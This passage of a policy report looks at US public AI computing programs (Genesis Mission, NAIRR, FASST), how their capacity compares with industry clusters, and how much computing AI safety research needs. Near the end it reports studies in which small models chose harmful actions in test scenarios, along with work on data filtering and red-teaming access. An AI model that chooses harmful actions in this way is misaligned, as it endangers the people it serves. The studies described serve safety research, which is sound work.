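These come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5 billion, and it is unclear whether the larger figure includes DOE's awards. The largest item was for fiscal 2027, for which Congress had not yet passed spending bills. The White House also says the agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities. So the $5 billion is best read as a broad total for AI-related science, only some of which will pay for computers.

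In March 2026, DOE invited proposals for $293 million in funding. Small Phase I teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI gives them a measurable advantage in one piece of research. Phase II teams could normally get $6 million to $15 million over three years.

The department chose 278 projects in July. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Most were in Phase I. The largest, Prometheus, could receive $60 million over three years to use AI in the design, licensing and operation of nuclear reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) adds that the award is subject to appropriations and that industry has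 promised more than $200 million in cost sharing.

In October, DOE added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, although the 278 earlier projects and these 18 make 296. One new project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for crop and microbe engineering, and another will build a digital copy of a fusion device. The two rounds total over $400 million, well above the $293 million on offer, probably because the longer awards depend on money from future years. DOE had warned in July that selecting a project did not commit the department to funding it.

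Companies have also promised substantial support. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, consisting of computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that company commitments totaled $2.5 billion by late November.

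Individual pledges suggest that little of this is cash. Google offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft's $60 million consists of $40 million in credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Credits are useful to scientists who would otherwise have to buy them, but DOE can't spend them on machines or salaries. If companies value the credits at their usual prices, the pledges also cost them less than their stated value. Genesis could come to depend on its donors, as critics fear NAIRR will.

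### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The executive order provided no money. DOE's first Genesis awards, worth $320 million in December 2025, seem to have combined new work with programs it had already planned. Zhang notes that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, and Lockwood counts $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing program, among the awards. For awards like these, "Genesis" is largely a new label, which makes the program look bigger than it is but doesn't necessarily take anything away from other scientists.

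Lockwood's more serious charge is that, as he understands it, DOE took the $293 million from the research budgets of its program offices, which then had to compete to get it back as Genesis money. Good projects that have no use for AI would lose out under that arrangement. Lockwood offers no budget documents, but IFP independently found that most Genesis funding came from DOE's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own research funds. The $150 million in new civilian money from the 2025 law covers at most about a quarter of the $613 million in the two packages.

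DOE created a separate Office of AI and Quantum in late 2025, and Cho reported that scientists also feared the new office would shrink the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The administration requested $1.2 billion for the new office for fiscal 2027. According to AIP, the same budget request would have cut funding for DOE's modeling of the Earth and environment by 76% and directed some of the remaining work toward AI and Genesis. It would have cut funding for computing research by only 1%.

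In November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding" and that he was pressing Congress for more. The two sides may partly mean different things by diversion, since money moved from a physics program to an AI project in physics leaves the program's budget but still funds physics. Still, with so little new funding, it is hard to see how Genesis could have grown this much without using existing budgets. There is much less evidence about which projects, if any, lost money as a result.

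Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft in November 2026 recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, roughly a fifth of the yearly amount in the failed AI Act. Congress has not settled the funding, and a temporary spending law keeps DOE at its 2026 level until December 11.

Genesis also has no statute of its own. A future president could revoke Executive Order 14363, and no law obliges DOE to keep the platform running. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach the scale he wants unless Congress adopts it.

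### One department in charge

The NSCI's council had to coordinate agencies that controlled their own machines and budgets. Genesis gives the main job to one department, which owns the laboratories and most of the computers involved. This probably helps explain why Genesis had a platform to show within eight months. A single official could settle questions, such as whose accounts to accept, that might have taken an interagency committee much longer.

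Housing the program in one department risks letting DOE's interests shape it. The NAIRR task force rejected a single-agency design for that reason, and the 26 challenges came from existing laboratory projects, which suggests that the concern was sound. In *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, the Good Science Project complains that too few people have publicly asked why Genesis is at DOE. It mentions one unimpressed insider who stays quiet because their organization is applying for Genesis money. This is only an anonymous anecdote, but people do have an incentive to stay quiet when the department that runs the program also funds so many of those who could judge it.

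The contrast with the NSCI has also weakened since July. DOE can direct its own laboratories but not NASA, NSF or the Defense Department. For those agencies, the order relies on White House coordination, "subject to available appropriations", much the same arrangement that left the NSCI without money of its own. The budget director, who co-chaired the NSCI's council, has a smaller role this time and mainly receives the annual report before it goes to the president.

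## Whether public computing power can matter for AI capability and safety research

Neither NAIRR nor the Genesis Mission has enough computing power to train a model that could compete with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the gap is growing. Much AI safety research needs far less. Testing how training data changes a model's behavior can take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The bigger obstacles for safety research are getting time on the machines and access to the companies' models.

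### The gap in scale

Researchers compare AI machines with different chips in "H100 equivalents", the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of data centers. It puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

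El Capitan was the largest known public AI machine in May 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, it had less than a quarter of the performance of the original Colossus, which then had about 200,000 H100 equivalents. El Capitan therefore has fewer than 50,000 H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 is about 30 times as large as El Capitan.

| Machine | Owner or host | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
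| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| Solstice, as designed | Argonne (DOE) | about 250,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore (DOE) | under 50,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge (DOE) | about 25,000 |

The figures for Solstice and Lux are rough. They assume that each of the machines' newer GPUs is worth about 2.5 H100s.

Public capacity is growing too. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Lux entered the November TOP500 in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The same month, the Texas Advanced Computing Center opened Horizon, the fastest US academic supercomputer, to its first users (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The center planned about 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for Horizon, more than the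 main federally supported machines in the NAIRR pilot had combined.

Companies are building faster than the government. By Epoch AI's count, the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Solstice would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's present capacity, and a seven-month delay could halve its size relative to the largest data center.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines around the world, found that the public sector's share of performance fell from 60% in 2019 to about 20% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. If both rates had continued, the public share would have been about 14% in 2026. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputing, so the decline is more certain than the exact percentages. In a newer estimate based on who owns the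 chips, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Governments can rent computing as well as own it, so a low public share doesn't necessarily keep public researchers off large machines. But they would need much more money. FASST's proposed $2.4 billion a year is about 1% of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), though Amazon's total also pays for things other than AI. A budget breakdown in Hoisie's *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (2025), a Brookhaven National Laboratory presentation, suggests that only about $1 billion of the $2.4 billion was for computing. The hardware in the original Colossus cost $7 billion, which would have taken FASST's whole budget for almost three years and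 left nothing for staff or electricity.

Staff are scarce too. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people who can build scientific AI models earn far more in industry, and that budget cuts and departures have already strained the laboratories. Gil, who runs Genesis, has been vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, according to Liu's *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026).

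### What public machines have trained

Public supercomputers can run the same kind of training as company clusters. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. A model that size doesn't fit on one GPU, so the team divided individual layers among GPUs, put successive layers on different groups of GPUs, and ran copies of this arrangement on different batches of text. Using 3,072 GPUs, about a twelfth of Frontier, they reached about 32% of the chips' theoretical speed on the trillion-parameter model. They were testing speed and did not train the model to completion.

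The result allows an estimate of how long Frontier would need to train GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If all of Frontier's GPUs ran at 32% of their theoretical speed, they would need about seven weeks to do that many. So a public machine that reached exascale in 2022 could, on paper, have trained a leading model of 2023 if DOE had reserved the whole machine for it. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 would need about half a day for the same training run.

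The models that researchers have finished training on federal machines are much smaller. In 2023 the company Together and its academic partners trained RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open-weight language models with up to 7 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs of Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but did not match Meta's LLaMA model of the same size. The developers partly blamed Summit's older chips, which lacked a number format that makes large training runs more stable. Oak Ridge researchers later used Frontier to train FORGE, a set of models with up to about 20 billion parameters, on scientific articles.

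Aurora's best-known AI result is in weather forecasting. Hatanpää and colleagues (*AERIS*, 2025) trained models with up to 80 billion parameters on decades of weather records, sustaining about 10 exaflops in low-precision arithmetic. The models' forecasts beat the European weather center's conventional ensemble and stayed stable for up to 90 days. Argonne has also trained language models on Aurora under the name AuroraGPT, but only at the 7-billion-parameter scale.

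Federal money can also pay for open models that aren't trained on federal computers. In August 2025, NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million, about half each, to a project led by Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Ai2 publishes its training data and code along with its finished models, so outsiders can trace a model's behavior back to the data it learned from. Its Olmo 3 models, released that November, have up to 32 billion parameters.

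The public sector is still not near the frontier of AI. Companies made more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Klosowski 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*). Public computing has contributed more to capability in areas such as weather, where the government has the data and scientists can check the answers.

Public computing power may matter even if it doesn't produce a frontier model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and industry will gain more than the one that builds the best systems. On this view, giving thousands of scientists good tools is a better use of public money than one attempt at a frontier model. But public computing centers aren't fully ready to provide those tools. Lockwood (2026) found in *SC'26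 recap* that scientists had started running AI agents such as Claude Code on supercomputers before most centers had prepared for them. Lockwood works for a data storage company, but he also cites a Harvard team's measurements, which showed that agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did. That can slow a shared machine for everyone.

### How much computing safety research needs

Answering some safety questions requires training a model from scratch. A researcher who wants to know whether a kind of text makes models behave badly has to train one model with the text and another without it, then compare them. Researchers can't run this experiment on a finished model, and companies rarely publish experiments like it on their own models.

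The clearest example is Britain's Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each containing a GPU of the H100's generation. Tice and colleagues (2026) used it in *Alignment Pretraining* to study whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI that misbehaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios in which an AI had to choose between a safe action and a harmful one. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding many synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate to 9%. The effect shrank but did not disappear after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The tests measured what small models choose in written scenarios, so the effect on a large agent doing real work could be quite different.

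Training such models takes a modest amount of computing. At about six operations per parameter for each token, one model trained on roughly 500 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10^22 operations, or around 15,000 GPU hours at typical efficiency. All of Isambard-AI could supply that in less than three hours. A hundred such models would use less than 2% of what Lux could supply in a year, even if its newer GPUs were no faster than H100s. Renting GPUs for 15,000 hours is still a serious expense for a university group, particularly since one experiment needs several models.

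O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used models of the same size in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They removed text about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material and were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. This kind of finding matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards that its developer added at the end of training.

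Other risks appear only in large models. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing AI*, found that large enough models could memorize passages after training on them only once, which can expose private information. They also tested a training method that prevents this memorization. As part of the work, they used Frontier to fine-tune a model with 405 billion parameters. A laboratory limited to small models could have missed the problem.

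A researcher who wants to look inside a finished model has a different difficulty. Just storing a 405-billion-parameter model in the usual 16-bit format takes about 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF funded with $9 million and Northeastern University leads, spreads this cost over many users. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on GPUs at the supercomputing center in Illinois that also runs Delta and DeltaAI for NAIRR. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *NNsight and NDIF*:

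1. The researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer. It specifies which of the model's internal signals to record or change.
2. The software sends these instructions to the shared model.
3. The server runs the model, makes the changes partway through its calculation, and returns only the requested results.

A researcher could, for example, suppress a signal that seems to represent a false belief and see whether the answer changes. Many people can share one copy of the model, so NDIF can serve them with fairly few GPUs. Its main contribution so far is access, and its value for safety will depend on what its users discover.

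NAIRR can support AI safety research. In 2024, NSF named safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of the NAIRR pilot's first priorities. This encouraged safety researchers to apply but did not reserve any computing for them.

### Testing models for weapons risks

DOE has a role in safety that no university could fill, because its staff know how nuclear weapons work and are cleared to discuss it. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the department to build testbeds and tools to check whether models could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and to develop "model guardrails" against this. Hoisie lists these duties among DOE's AI work in a presentation dated three days after President Trump revoked the order.

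Some of the work continued voluntarily. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration to tell dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The government's main contribution was knowing which questions are worrying, and the project needed little computing compared with training a model.

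Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 restored part of the mandate as a policy recommendation. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead testing of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies with weapons expertise. DOE can therefore still take part, but the 2023 order's specific instructions to it no longer apply.

### Access to the companies' models

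Advocates of more public computing for safety research often argue that researchers need independence from the companies they study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that companies' terms of service can expose researchers to account suspensions or legal threats for testing models in ways the companies dislike. Researchers with a public computing allocation can avoid these risks by running open-weight models.

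The most capable models are closed, and a larger public machine does not change that. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outsiders who see only a model's answers will miss faults that they could find by examining its internal workings. NDIF gives that kind of access only to models whose developers have released the weights. DOE's planners also saw how much depended on the companies. The list of ideas for a revised FASST in Hoisie's presentation began with first-class access to leading models, ahead of more computing.

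Public facilities could still help if the companies agreed, or if Congress required them to. A national laboratory could hold a copy of a closed model on a secure machine, where approved researchers could examine it but not remove it. The laboratories already protect weapons secrets, so this seems feasible. But the agreement would be much harder to get than the GPUs, and lack of access seems to limit research on frontier models more than lack of computing power does.

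### Open-weight models as a substitute

Another objection is that it would be wasteful for the government to pay for training models, because safety researchers can learn most of what they need from open-weight models, which companies have already paid to train and which are free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026.

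This argument is persuasive for a lot of work, including most research on how models represent ideas or respond to attacks. It is also a good reason for public programs not to fund a general-purpose competitor to the companies' models. But public computing is still needed, because the largest open models require many GPUs just to run. Developers also seldom publish their full training data, so researchers can't use these models to answer the questions that the British experiments addressed. And the supply of open models could stop, since a company can decide to keep its next model closed.

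A similar argument supports public funding for research without an obvious commercial return. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that decades of NSF-funded research helped lead to today's AI. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Companies pay for safety research, but they have less reason to fund work that would help competitors just as much or show that their own product is unsafe.

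### Whether safety would get a share

More public computing could also speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safety. DOE's planners have been fairly open about their priorities. A line in Hoisie's presentation favors investing in "non-commercial AI capabilities rather than on mitigating AI risks", much as Stevens had argued earlier. The Genesis challenges are nearly all about using AI for science, energy and security, and scientists in those fields will naturally get most of the time on DOE's machines. NAIRR requires an AI component, but both a study of deception and a model that predicts battery performance meet that requirement.

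CSIS warns that Genesis models trained on sensitive federal data could leak information useful for weapons. It also notes that the executive order acknowledges the conflict between security and openness but does not say how to manage it. A well-run program would need safety research just to release its models responsibly.

Public computing probably has little effect on the frontier, because the companies have much more computing power. A better weather model on Aurora does little to speed up the arrival of a dangerous general-purpose system. Work on self-improving models or research agents is a more plausible concern, because other developers could copy the methods even if DOE's own models were modest.

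Safety research doesn't need most of the time on any machine, which is the best reply to the worry about priorities. Even a 2% reserve on Lux would support many experiments and take very little time from the other sciences. The reserve would also have to come with money for salaries, since NAIRR's experience shows that computing time is of limited use to a group without funding. Without a reserve, safety researchers have to compete in reviews that mostly reward other goals, and a bigger machine may not give them much more computing time than they get now.
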